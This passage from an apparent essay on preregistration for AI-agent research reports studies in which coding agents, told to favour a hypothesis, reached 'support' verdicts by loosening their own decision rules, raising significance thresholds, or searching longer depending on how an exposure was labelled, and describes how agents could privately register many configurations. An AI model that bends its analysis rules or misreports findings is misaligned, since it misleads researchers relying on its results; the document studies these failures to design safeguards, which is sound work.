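Researchers who study people also make these choices before registering, but they can rarely run the whole study first to see which choices work, as an agent often can. VentureBeat reported that Karpathy's agent completed 126 training experiments in one night. At that pace, an agent could try the filtering experiment under many settings and register only the most favourable one.

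The pilot history in Vaccaro's template would cover how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Its accuracy depends on the researchers' honesty, though Vaccaro argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Some projects already disclose this kind of information. The third registration in *What Does a Harness Repair?* states that its writers knew the results of two earlier studies, so they were not blind to the direction of the pattern they were testing.

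### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a protocol that relies less on researchers' honesty. The researcher develops the procedure on current language models, registers it, and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The confirmatory data can't exist at registration because the model that will produce them hasn't been released. The researcher may have p-hacked the procedure on an older model, but a p-hacked procedure often fails on a new one.

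The registration must define eligible models precisely enough that a stranger could decide whether any new release qualifies. It can specify model families, a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on unusable answers. It should also fix the prompts, the settings, the formula for the outcome and a rule for new families.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no true effect. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so the correct share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and decided which day had fewer calories. In the full dataset, the later day had fewer calories half the time.

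Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies, although some combinations gave no usable answers. The configurations varied the prompt, the randomness of the output and whether the model saw one item at a time or ten. Small changes could have large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 11–13% when it read them in batches. They counted a configuration as a hack if its result was at least three percentage points above the true value, then checked whether it was also a hack on the next model released.

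| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Later day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks found | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Same measure in the preregistered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

On 25 March 2026, Thomas and colleagues preregistered the procedure for the test in the last row. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok.

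A researcher who tries to beat the protocol gains only a little. Thomas and colleagues simulated one researcher who registers the most extreme configuration on the latest model, and another who registers the configuration that has worked most often so far. At least 60% of the hacks still failed. Within each company's models, at least half failed, but some of those groups were small. In a version of the diary task with a real effect added, testing the next model detected the effect about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model. Someone registering on a random day during the study would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model.

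The protocol does not eliminate false results. Four of the six models released after registration were vulnerable to at least one of the hacks. A configuration that had hacked one model also hacked the next 26% of the time, while an average configuration produced a false effect about 12% of the time across all the published results for the reviews. A researcher who picks a known hack therefore still has an advantage.

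For the diaries, the same two figures are 24% and 27%, which suggests that many of those hacks were chance results. With 100 pairs, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached it. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, but the high failure rate on this task is weaker evidence that the protocol stops successful p-hacking.

An agent could also register many configurations privately and reveal only the one that succeeds on the next model. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a registration website, blocks near-duplicate plans and that the OSF makes its registrations public after a delay. The next eligible model may also be a poor instrument, as Luna was for Han and Kim, so the registration can require it to pass a separate test first.

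The protocol's main limit is that it applies only where a language model does the measuring. If the filtering agent uses a language model to identify low-quality text, it can register the prompt and wait for a new model to do the sorting, but the unfiltered group would still train at the wrong learning rate. Thomas and colleagues also tested only two tasks, each with two possible answers, so the protocol may work differently for longer outputs or numerical scores.

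### More code, fresh data or an outside reviewer

The choices made before registration need different remedies.

| Choice | Main remedy | In the filtering experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning of the baseline | More code | Search the same settings for both groups |
| Benchmark | More code | Select question sets by a written rule |
| Model tested | More code | Train every size on a registered list and report them all |
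| Prompts | Fresh data | Sort the text with a model released later |
| Model used as judge | Fresh data | Compare its verdicts with new human labels |
| Question and estimand | Outside reviewer | Decide whether each group should have its own settings |

More code can bring the tuning inside the commitment. The agent registers the search for good settings instead of the settings themselves:

```
for text in [filtered, unfiltered]:
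    for rate in LEARNING_RATES:            # six values
        score[rate] = mean validation accuracy over 3 tuning seeds
    best_rate[text] = rate with the highest score
```

This takes 2 × 6 × 3 = 36 extra training runs, nearly as many as the 40 in the experiment itself. Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a very low learning rate instead, which takes less compute. The small models' rankings of the 23 ways of preparing text then had a correlation above 0.95 with those of a larger, tuned model.

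The search can still be unfair if the learning rates on the list suit only one group, or if other important settings are left untuned. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine things to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including batch size and weight decay, and recommends a comparable tuning budget for each method. Matching computing resources alone is a weaker safeguard. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) runs the original code with the same hardware, time limit and scoring as the agent's version, so the agent can't win through extra resources, but it could still win by finding a better learning rate for code that nobody had tuned.

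A program can also choose the benchmark. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tested rules for selecting a few datasets that rank models in the same order as a full collection. For time series classification, the ranking from five of the 112 datasets had a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. For recommender systems, the rules did little better than random selection. Somebody still has to decide which datasets belong in the full collection.

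Fresh data help when the agent may have fitted its choices to the old data. For prompts, a researcher can get fresh data by running them on a new model. For a benchmark, a researcher can hold back questions until after registration, as *What Does a Harness Repair?* did with its test rows, but the agent must have no access to them during the pilot. For a model used as a judge or to label text, people can label a new sample. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, false positives stayed around 10% when researchers used 100 human labels alone, but were 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors.

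Fresh data would not have exposed the undertuned baseline, and code can't determine which estimand matters. Someone who knows the field and has no stake in the result has to review those choices. Carro and colleagues point to medicine, where most countries require regulators to approve a trial's methods and analysis before it starts. If the agent hands over its pilot logs, a reviewer of the filtering experiment could ask why it tuned the learning rate only on filtered text. Those logs may reveal which group did better, so the reviewer should first assess the design without seeing the scores.

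## Who decides what the result means?

Suppose an outside reviewer has approved the filtering experiment, the agent has tuned both groups fairly, and nobody has changed a file. The script reports that filtering raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.6. Someone still has to describe this result in words, and they could defend three different descriptions.

| Sentence in the abstract | Rule that would justify it |
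|---|---|
| Filtering improves accuracy | A one-sided test at the 5% level, which gives p = 0.045 |
| Filtering failed to improve accuracy | A two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives p = 0.09, with every non-significant result counted as a failure |
| The experiment can't tell | An interval that includes both zero and gains large enough to matter |

The last lines of this experiment's script classify the interval as one of Lakens and DeBruine's three outcomes, here "inconclusive". If the script had stopped at the interval, the agent could have chosen any of the three after seeing the result.

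### Similar numbers, different verdicts

Current agents do disagree in this way. In *NIBench*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the raw tables from a large Alzheimer's disease study and asked whether the data supported each of 36 claims, contradicted it or left it undetermined. Each agent judged every claim three times, giving 108 verdicts per agent.

The agents' code reproduced their reported numbers in all 18 runs, but each agent matched the experts' verdict only 79 times out of 108 (73.1%). Claude was more often too certain (18 times) than too cautious (11 times), while GPT-6 Astra was more often too cautious (22 times) than too certain (7 times).

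One claim was that healthy people with signs of two Alzheimer's-related proteins, amyloid and tau, develop dementia sooner than people with neither. Both agents found six cases of dementia among the 36 people with both proteins and two among more than 300 people with neither. Claude estimated that the risk at any given time was 29.8 times as high in the first group, with an interval from 5.7 to 157, and called the claim supported. GPT-6 Astra estimated that it was 45.2 times as high, with an interval from 8.9 to 229.5, but called the claim undetermined because so few people had developed dementia.

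So the agent with the larger estimate gave the weaker verdict. The experts sided with Claude because the claim was only about which group progressed faster. But a researcher could reasonably require a minimum number of cases before drawing a conclusion, and a registered rule would have had to specify whether this study required one.

### An instruction that changed the verdict

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction could change an agent's verdict without changing its estimates. They had Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents used the survey data that human teams had analysed in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. Each agent wrote a plan of up to 750 words before running any analysis,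 then carried out the plan and chose a verdict: support, lack of support or not testable.

Each agent completed 20 runs with neutral instructions and another 20 with added instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to favour the hypothesis | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
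| Estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that ended in "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed no more than they might have by chance, but its most common verdict reversed. Someone who checked only the regressions would have thought the instruction had almost no effect.

Some of Claude Code's conclusions show how it reached them. In one run, it decided after the analysis that 16 of 18 effects pointing in the expected direction counted as support. If the effects were independent and equally likely to point either way, at least 16 would point in the expected direction less than 0.1% of the time. But all 18 came from the same surveys, so a chance pattern in one could easily appear in the others. In another run, the main test in its own plan was not significant, so it used a looser count of individual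 results instead. In a third, it raised the significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the biased instruction, the number of Claude Code's plans with an explicit rule fell from 11 to 8, and the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from 10 to 2. But missing rules seem to be only part of the explanation, because at least six of the eight runs with a rule ended in "support" under the biased instruction, compared with none of the 11 under neutral instructions.

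A prose rule therefore gave little protection when the agent that wrote it also judged whether the results met it. Some rules written under biased instructions may also have been easier to satisfy, since only two of those plans required several outcomes to be significant, compared with six under neutral instructions. If a program applied the rule, the agent couldn't ignore it, but someone would still have to check beforehand that the rule was strict enough.

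The experiment covers one dataset and two agents running on models that newer ones have since replaced. It also tests whether agents obey an explicit request, and Codex mostly did not. When Alizadeh and colleagues instead told the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy, "support" verdicts rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, and the average estimates barely changed. Miao and colleagues found that similar beliefs did shift agents' findings on this question. The results may differ partly because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from all the statistical models an agent ran, while Miao and colleagues compared the estimates that agents chose to report.

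Human analysts can also draw conclusions that their results don't support. Among the human teams that analysed these data, the share of results supporting the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions. Nobody had told those teams to favour an answer, so the study can't show whether people would have followed such an instruction as readily as Claude Code did.

The topic alone can change an agent's conclusion. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents simulated health records in which an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were identical in every version, but Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol, "exposure X" or COVID-19 vaccination. One agent, GLM-5.2, concluded that the exposure caused cancer in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccination runs.

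In Yang's experiment, the estimates also changed. When the label was vaccination, GLM-5.2 more often adjusted for clinic visits and medication recorded after the exposure, which hid part of the harm. Stating the estimand raised the vaccination figure from 12% to 28%, and also pointing out which variables came after the exposure raised it to 46%. A registered script would have removed the choice of variables. Yang did not test whether the agents would still have reached different verdicts if given the same estimate.

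### Registering the sentence

A researcher can register the wording along with the decision rule. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, did this for SPECFORM, a randomised experiment. Two language models turned short accounts of psychological theories into programs. Some accounts were connected prose, and others presented the same statements as labelled instructions. Panossian predicted that the two models' programs would behave more alike when written from labelled instructions.

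Panossian sealed the plan with an outside timestamp in August 2026. A public random-number service then published the number that determined which accounts got which format, so nobody could have known the assignment when Panossian sealed the plan. For each possible outcome, the plan specified the verdict and what Panossian could write.

| Outcome | Verdict | What Panossian could write |
|---|---|---|
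| The run broke an integrity rule | Invalid | That the study was invalid and why, with no scientific conclusion |
| The run was valid but failed at least one criterion | Not supported | That the hypothesis "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions", followed by every failed criterion and the estimates |
| The run was valid and passed every criterion | Supported | A paragraph and a technical sentence written in advance, and nothing beyond them |

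Panossian checked 27 criteria for each of two hypotheses on two numerical scales, for a total of 108 checks. The results passed 19, so Panossian had to report "not supported".

For the second hypothesis, the programs became more alike on one scale, with a p-value of 0.00125, which survives a correction for all 20 of the study's main tests. On the other scale, the effect was about a seventh as large and fell short of the registered minimum. The abstract discusses the result on the first scale but reports the registered verdict. Registering the wording of the conclusion in advance fixed what the paper concluded, but not how much attention it gave to the exception.

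A rule that requires 108 passes can reject a real effect, so "not supported" here means only that the results did not meet a very strict standard. The stronger evidence against Panossian's prediction is that one of the two main measures stayed close to chance throughout, between 0.47 and 0.52, when the plan required 0.80.

Panossian still had to make one judgment after the seal. While the program was testing the second hypothesis, a local security check timed out and three runs had to be repeated. This broke a rule that every run should succeed at the first attempt, so the program recorded the verdict "invalid". Panossian reported "not supported" instead, reasoning that the rule only counted attempts and the data were intact.

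That argument is reasonable, and it did not help the hypothesis. But Panossian had fixed the order of the checks in advance partly to stop anyone from deciding later whether an integrity failure was fatal or cosmetic. If the results had passed all 108 checks, someone could have made the same argument with a much stronger motive.

### Letting code write the results

A reporting function can apply this idea automatically. In the filtering experiment, the agent could register one sentence for each verdict:

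```
SENTENCES = {
    corroborated: "Filtering raised accuracy by {gain} points ({low} to {high}).",
    falsified:    "Any gain from filtering was below one point ({low} to {high}).",
    inconclusive: "The experiment can't show whether filtering helps ({low} to {high})."
}
print SENTENCES[verdict]
```

CONFIRM likewise uses fixed checks instead of the language model to decide the verdict, but a researcher who writes a reporting function also has to make its wording match the decision rule. The script returns "corroborated" for an interval from 0.1 to 1.3 points, so the first sentence on the list must not describe the gain as worthwhile, which the script defines as at least one point. The list also needs a fourth sentence for cases where the script withholds a verdict because crashes differ between the groups.

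For the reporting function, Peikert and colleagues point to an R package called report, which describes results, including effect sizes, in prose. Using it in the registered script stops an agent from choosing between "modest" and "substantial" after seeing the number. But a general label doesn't show whether the effect matters in a particular field. The researcher also still writes the discussion afterwards, and could describe an "inconclusive" result as "promising" there. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the abstract and discussion with the registered sentence.

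### When a correct test misses the theory

A registered sentence can accurately describe a test that provides little evidence about the theory behind it. One of Peikert and colleagues' examples shows why code can't settle whether a test bears on the theory. Researchers who want to know whether a task's novelty affects people's reaction times register an analysis that adjusts for two covariates, working memory and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). In the real data, the two scores are so closely related that the model can't reliably separate their effects, so the researchers combine them into a single intelligence score.

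This change is minor for the theory about novelty, because the researchers' prediction about reaction times didn't depend on their assumption that the two abilities were distinct. A researcher who studies the structure of intelligence might read the same result as a sign that the two abilities are one. For that researcher the finding is exploratory, because the idea came from the data.

Comparing the two scripts would show the same changed lines in both cases, so someone who knows the theory has to decide whether those changes alter how it is tested. Even in the first case, the researchers should also report the original analysis.

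The filtering experiment has a similar problem. Suppose the agent's theory is that low-quality text harms a model by teaching it false statements. A registered gain in accuracy would fit that theory, but it would also fit the theory that the filter happens to keep text resembling exam questions. A correct script could still fail to distinguish the two. A better test would remove only the false statements and leave the style of the text unchanged.

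### Is preregistration redundant?

Some psychologists think this problem undermines the case for preregistration altogether. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), by Aba Szollosi, Chris Donkin and five colleagues, first circulated as "Preregistration is redundant, at best". They argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory, and that this link is usually weak in psychology. Registering a random guess about an experiment's outcome doesn't make the guess more useful, even if it turns out to be right.

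They also reject the milder claim that registering a study makes researchers think harder about their theories, because more thinking isn't necessarily better and nobody has explained why researchers would learn how to improve a theory by filling in a plan. In *Arrested Theory Development* (2021), Szollosi and Donkin trace psychology's failed replications to theories flexible enough to explain almost any result. They think a good theory is hard to adjust without spoiling its explanation. They see no special problem with an explanation devised after the results, as long as researchers then test it as rigorously as any other.

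The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers answered the 2020 paper sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, published on Bayesian Spectacles. He agrees that preregistration can't rescue a weak theory and that researchers shouldn't treat it as a mark of quality. He also agrees that data collected before a theory was proposed can support it, provided those data did not shape the theory.

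Wagenmakers objects that the critics overlook the main purpose of preregistration, which is to stop researchers from testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. Hindsight makes such a hypothesis seem more plausible, and a dated plan distinguishes it from a real prediction. The critics reply that a strong theory determines which comparisons to make, so researchers have nothing to choose. Wagenmakers doubts that psychology has any theory that strong, and points out that even astrophysicists often hide the results from themselves while they settle on an analysis.

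Wagenmakers has the stronger argument about redundancy. A vague theory allows more analyses than a precise one, so researchers with weak theories have the most to gain from committing to a single analysis. But the critics are right that this commitment provides only a trustworthy answer to the question the script tests. Writing the decision rule as code can expose an idea that isn't ready to test, as Lakens and DeBruine noted, but it doesn't supply the missing prediction. Nosek, Beck and colleagues acknowledge in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* that writing the report still takes good judgment and humility about what to claim.

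Wagenmakers argues for preregistration because people are biased, and he accepts that an ideal reasoner with complete, unbiased data would not need it. Yang's agents fell well short of that ideal. After Claude Opus 4.8 fitted the correct model, which showed that the exposure was harmful, it ran about one further command on average when the exposure was labeled alcohol and 4.5 when it was labeled vaccination. In a second set of records, which Yang built so that the exposure was harmless, three of the four agents searched longer when the label was alcohol, although the difference was slight for Claude.

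## Can the analyst be frozen instead of the script?

Committing to one script may only lock in an arbitrary choice. The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* makes this objection using the football project, in which 29 teams disagreed about whether referees were biased. If chance had decided which teams preregistered, and readers gave preregistered results more weight, chance could also have decided whether readers believed that referees were biased. A team that registers one of 29 equally good analyses has much the same problem. The essay recommends running all the justifiable analyses, or a representative sample of them. If the results disagree, the data can't answer the question, and if they agree, preregistration was unnecessary.

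This argument is weaker when readers see only one result. Readers can estimate the false-positive rate of an analysis chosen before the data, even if it was chosen at random, whereas an unregistered analysis may be the most favourable of 29. But the objection applies to the script for the filtering experiment. The script uses one of at least 36 reasonable pipelines, and readers learn nothing about the others.

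A researcher could respond by registering the whole set of analyses, or by letting an agent choose the analysis and committing to the agent instead.

### Registering a set of analyses

A multiverse analysis of the filtering experiment would run all 36 pipelines and report every result. The table gives invented results for six of them. Each cell shows the gain in percentage points and the verdict under the registered decision rule.

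| What counts as a failed run | Average over all questions | Each question set counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| It crashed | 1.6, corroborated | 0.4, inconclusive |
| It crashed or its training error shot up | 1.8, corroborated | 0.5, inconclusive |
| It scored no better than guessing | 2.7, corroborated | 1.7, corroborated |

The registered script is the top right cell, so on its own it would report "inconclusive". The full table shows that filtering helped a little in every version and that the verdict depends mostly on how the agent averages accuracy. But the bottom row discards runs because of their results, so it arguably doesn't belong in the set. Without it, two of four results are corroborated instead of four of six.

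The set of analysis pipelines needs registering as much as a single script does, because a researcher who picks the set after seeing the results can leave out inconvenient pipelines. The registration also needs a rule for turning many results into one verdict, such as CONFIRM's requirement that 60% of the alternatives agree. That percentage is not the probability that the claim is true, because all the pipelines use the same training runs and one lucky batch of runs can raise every result. The researcher therefore has to test the whole set, including the rule, on simulated data with no effect.

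### Letting agents find the choices

Multiverse analysis used to take a lot of labour. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, cite a finance project in which 343 researchers spent the equivalent of 27 years testing six hypotheses about market trading. In a pilot study, they gave a similar task to 150 Claude Code agents, which estimated how trading in one large fund had changed each year from 2015 to 2024. The pilot took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. The table shows four of the six results.

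| What the agents measured | Median change per year | Width of the middle half of estimates | Choice that explained most variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −6.2% | 0.4 points | Logarithms or raw values |
| Market efficiency | −0.1% | 2.4 points | Whether to ignore the sign of the measure |
| Effect of a trade on the price | −10.3% | 10.3 points | Which measure to use |
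| Trading volume | 5.8% | 10.7 points | Dollars or shares |

Volume rose by about 6.1% a year in dollars but fell by 4.6% in shares. Both results can be correct because they estimate different quantities. Running both analyses exposes the ambiguity, but somebody still has to decide which one answers the question.

Using many agents did not ensure a wide range of analyses. All 150 fitted a trend line, perhaps because their instructions favoured a trend, whereas 58% of the human teams had calculated relative changes. For market efficiency, 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents chose one family of measures and all the Claude Opus agents chose another. When the agents read the five top-rated reports, many copied them without a clear reason. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

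Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the possible analysis choices and another rejects any that are invalid or redundant. The second agent also selects the significance test before the system computes any alternative results. Other agents write and check the code. They tested the system on ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper, and obtained 1,755 estimates. The share of analyses that found a statistically significant effect in the published direction ranged from 0% to 78%, depending on the paper and outcome.

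In one paper, all 216 analyses found a positive effect, although it was typically about half the published size. In another, 91 analyses (47%) supported the published conclusion, but 90 of them also found an "effect" before the treatment had taken place, which illustrates why agreement among analyses is weak evidence when they share a flaw.

The list of analyses can itself be arbitrary. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with a model from a different company, the overall verdict was the same for six of the ten papers. For one paper, support rose from 0% to 38% because the second model used a different significance test. For another, it rose from 10% to 46% because the second model's suggestions left out adjusting for a trend that had begun before the treatment. Gao and Xiao recommend combining suggestions from several models.

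*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) starts from finished analyses instead of a list. It reads the code, extracts each decision and groups the alternatives. Applied to 19 human analyses of the football data and 204 agent analyses from Bertran and colleagues' study of disagreement among AI analysts, it found 317 decisions, of which 17 were both common and contested. Bertran's group had listed eleven decisions by hand. Their list omitted 60% of the decisions that came up most often in the code, including several that appeared in more than half of the analyses.

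Balaji and colleagues also found that written reports omit many decisions. From the reports alone, their system recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. The reports describe finished work, not plans, but the result supports registering code.

The system maps rare decisions less reliably than common ones. Repeated runs on identical input found between 281 and 317 decisions, although two independent runs agreed on all 40 decisions that appeared in more than ten analyses. Mapping the 223 analyses cost $804. To use the method for a preregistration, a researcher could have agents analyse simulated data, then register the alternatives the agents used. The registered set would still omit any choice that no agent made.

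### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues let the agent explore the real data freely, then measure how much its choice of analysis depended on the result. A human analyst can't forget the data and start again, but an agent can. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one result, with its code and its p-value, u.
2. A program draws random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's saved code on each. A subsample is favourable if this gives a p-value of u or less, and unfavourable otherwise.
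3. A fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt and one subsample, and does the whole analysis from scratch. Nothing in its files reveals that this is a replay.
4. Once the copy has settled on an analysis, it reads a description of the original one and judges whether both test the same hypothesis with the same statistical model.
5. The program calculates how often the copies chose the original analysis on favourable subsamples (a₁) and on unfavourable ones (a₀).

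The program never puts the same observation into a subsample twice, because an agent might notice the duplicates and behave differently. It also updates the sample size in the data's documentation, because agents in early tests spent time trying to explain why the documented size didn't match the data.

The correction multiplies the original p-value by

λ = a₁ / [u a₁ + (1 − u) a₀]

If there is no effect, the denominator is the agent's overall chance of choosing this analysis, because a valid p-value is then u or less with probability u. If the agent is equally likely to choose the analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If it chooses the analysis only when the result is favourable, a₀ is 0 and the corrected p-value is 1.

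For example, GPT-6-Luna reported from the minimum-wage data that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with p = 0.0252. It chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the unfavourable ones, so

λ = 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) = 1.72

The corrected p-value is 0.0433, but this is an estimate from a finite number of replays, and its upper limit is 0.052. Gunsilius and colleagues could therefore no longer call the finding significant under their cautious rule. On the immigration data, the correction raised a p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299, which was still significant.

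Gunsilius and colleagues also tested the method on their simulated datasets, which describe trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. They again asked the agent for a compelling finding and replayed it 240 times for each dataset. The table shows how often each test reported a significant result.

| Test | No effect | Employment up 6.2 points | Employment up 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
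| The agent's own p-value | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| The p-value corrected by replay | 2.0% | 49.5% | 87.9% |
| One test of employment, fixed in advance | 5% by design | 78.8% | 99.0% |

With 640 replays, the corrected test gave false positives in 5 of 99 datasets, or 5.1%. With so few datasets, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. In 19 of the 99, none of the replays chose the original analysis, so the procedure had no estimate and counted the result as not significant. Some of the protection against false positives therefore comes from cases the method couldn't assess. On data from three real experiments with an invented treatment, the correction reduced the false positive rate from 97.1% to 5.9%.

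The advantage of fixing a test in advance is greater power. The fixed test detected the smaller effect in 79% of datasets, compared with about 50% for the replay method. Leaving out the 12 of 99 datasets in which the agent had chosen an outcome that the programme didn't affect raises the replay method's figure only to 56%.

Relying on the agent's own correction for multiple tests would be simpler, but the data also influence which tests it counts. In the minimum-wage task, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas replay raised it only to 0.053. The agent's count ranged from 6 to 194 across subsamples, and in at least a quarter of the replays it chose an analysis outside the original 26.

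### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues ask a different question: how extreme is a result compared with what other reasonable analyses of the same data would give? They measure this with the m-value, short for multiverse value. For a reported result t, it is

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share with a result ≥ t)

A small m-value means that few analyses gave a result as extreme in that direction. Miao and colleagues collect the comparison analyses with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 60 agents, a third favouring immigration, a third opposing it and a third with no stated view. A separate AI reviewer removed analyses with major errors, leaving 4,392 of about 6,000. The whole process cost about $100.

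The middle 95% of the results ran from strongly negative to significantly positive. Miao and colleagues also calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been typical of the agents' collection. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

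Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. But some human results may look extreme because the agents tried a narrower range of analyses. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent tried. In Gao and Xiao's market study, the agents likewise missed the approach most human teams used.

An ordinary m-value doesn't rule out p-hacking either. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for GPT-6-Luna's immigration result, but their replays showed that the agent favoured that analysis when it was significant. If most reasonable analyses point the same way, an agent can search for the most significant one and still report a typical result.

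The m-value also depends on which agents supply the comparison. Adding agents with more extreme beliefs can make an unusual result look normal without any change to the data. Rebuilding the collection with GPT-5.4 made little difference, and the two versions agreed 93% of the time on whether a human result was extreme. But newer models may be harder to steer. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents with opposing beliefs again reported opposing results. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the gap between those agents' results almost disappeared. Assigning different beliefs to newer models may therefore no longer produce results that cover the range of reasonable analyses.

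A corrected p-value estimates how easily chance and the agent's search could have produced the result if there were no effect, while an m-value shows whether other reasonable analyses of the same data give similar results. Registering a script prevents the search, so its p-value needs no such correction, but the script doesn't show what the other analyses would have found.

### Cost and data

Rerunning a frozen script costs almost nothing. Registering a set of analyses adds the work of listing and checking them, but running them is still cheap. Replay costs more because the agent repeats its whole investigation many times. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 240 replays would cost about $400, and the 3,000 replays in the minimum-wage study would cost about $5,000, although prices vary with the model and the task.

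Replay also needs many independent observations. In the simulated trials, each subsample contained a tenth of the data. A tenth of the filtering experiment's 20 pairs of training runs would be two pairs, which is too few for a useful analysis. The immigration data covered only 46 countries, so Gunsilius and colleagues used 16 in each subsample, about a third of the data, although their proof relies on subsamples being a small fraction of the whole. If the agent had also chosen how to train the models, each replay would have to train new ones.

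### Judgment that no rule covers

The strongest argument for committing to an agent is that it can handle cases nobody wrote a rule for. It can look at a strange graph and decide whether a sensor failed, or read two test questions and decide whether one paraphrases the other. Researchers can then use replay to test whether the agent is more likely to choose the resulting analysis when that analysis looks favourable.

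But replay corrects only for choices that depend on the data. Suppose an agent always treats questions about the same passage as independent. It will make that mistake in every replay, so λ will be 1 and the misleading p-value won't change. Gunsilius and colleagues assume the p-value would have been valid if someone had fixed the analysis in advance. The agent's code therefore still needs a trial run on simulated data in which questions are grouped by passage. Replay also wouldn't correct for a poorly tuned baseline, because the bias is already in the data that every copy receives.

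### What a frozen agent leaves open

Replay requires the same agent, but companies withdraw or update their models. Once that happens, nobody can repeat the correction, whereas a packaged script will still run. Miao and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for their method. A researcher can reduce the risk by running the replays immediately and publishing the logs, or by using a downloaded model and hashing its weights.

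Even an unchanged agent doesn't always give the same answer. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the full immigration dataset 20 more times, it led with its original analysis in 13 of them. Someone could run the agent until it produced a welcome result and present that run as the only one. Replaying one agent at a time wouldn't correct for this, because the person chose which run to report. A registration therefore has to state how many runs there will be and which one counts.

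The method also doesn't account for anything a person does during the analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues require a prompt written independently of the data and allow no feedback based on intermediate results. If a researcher reads the agent's first answer and asks it to try again without the managers, the researcher becomes part of the search and, unlike the agent, can't be reset and rerun. To rule this out, the researcher would have to register the prompt, the exact model, its tools and the plan for the replays before the agent opens the data, and then not intervene until it has finished.
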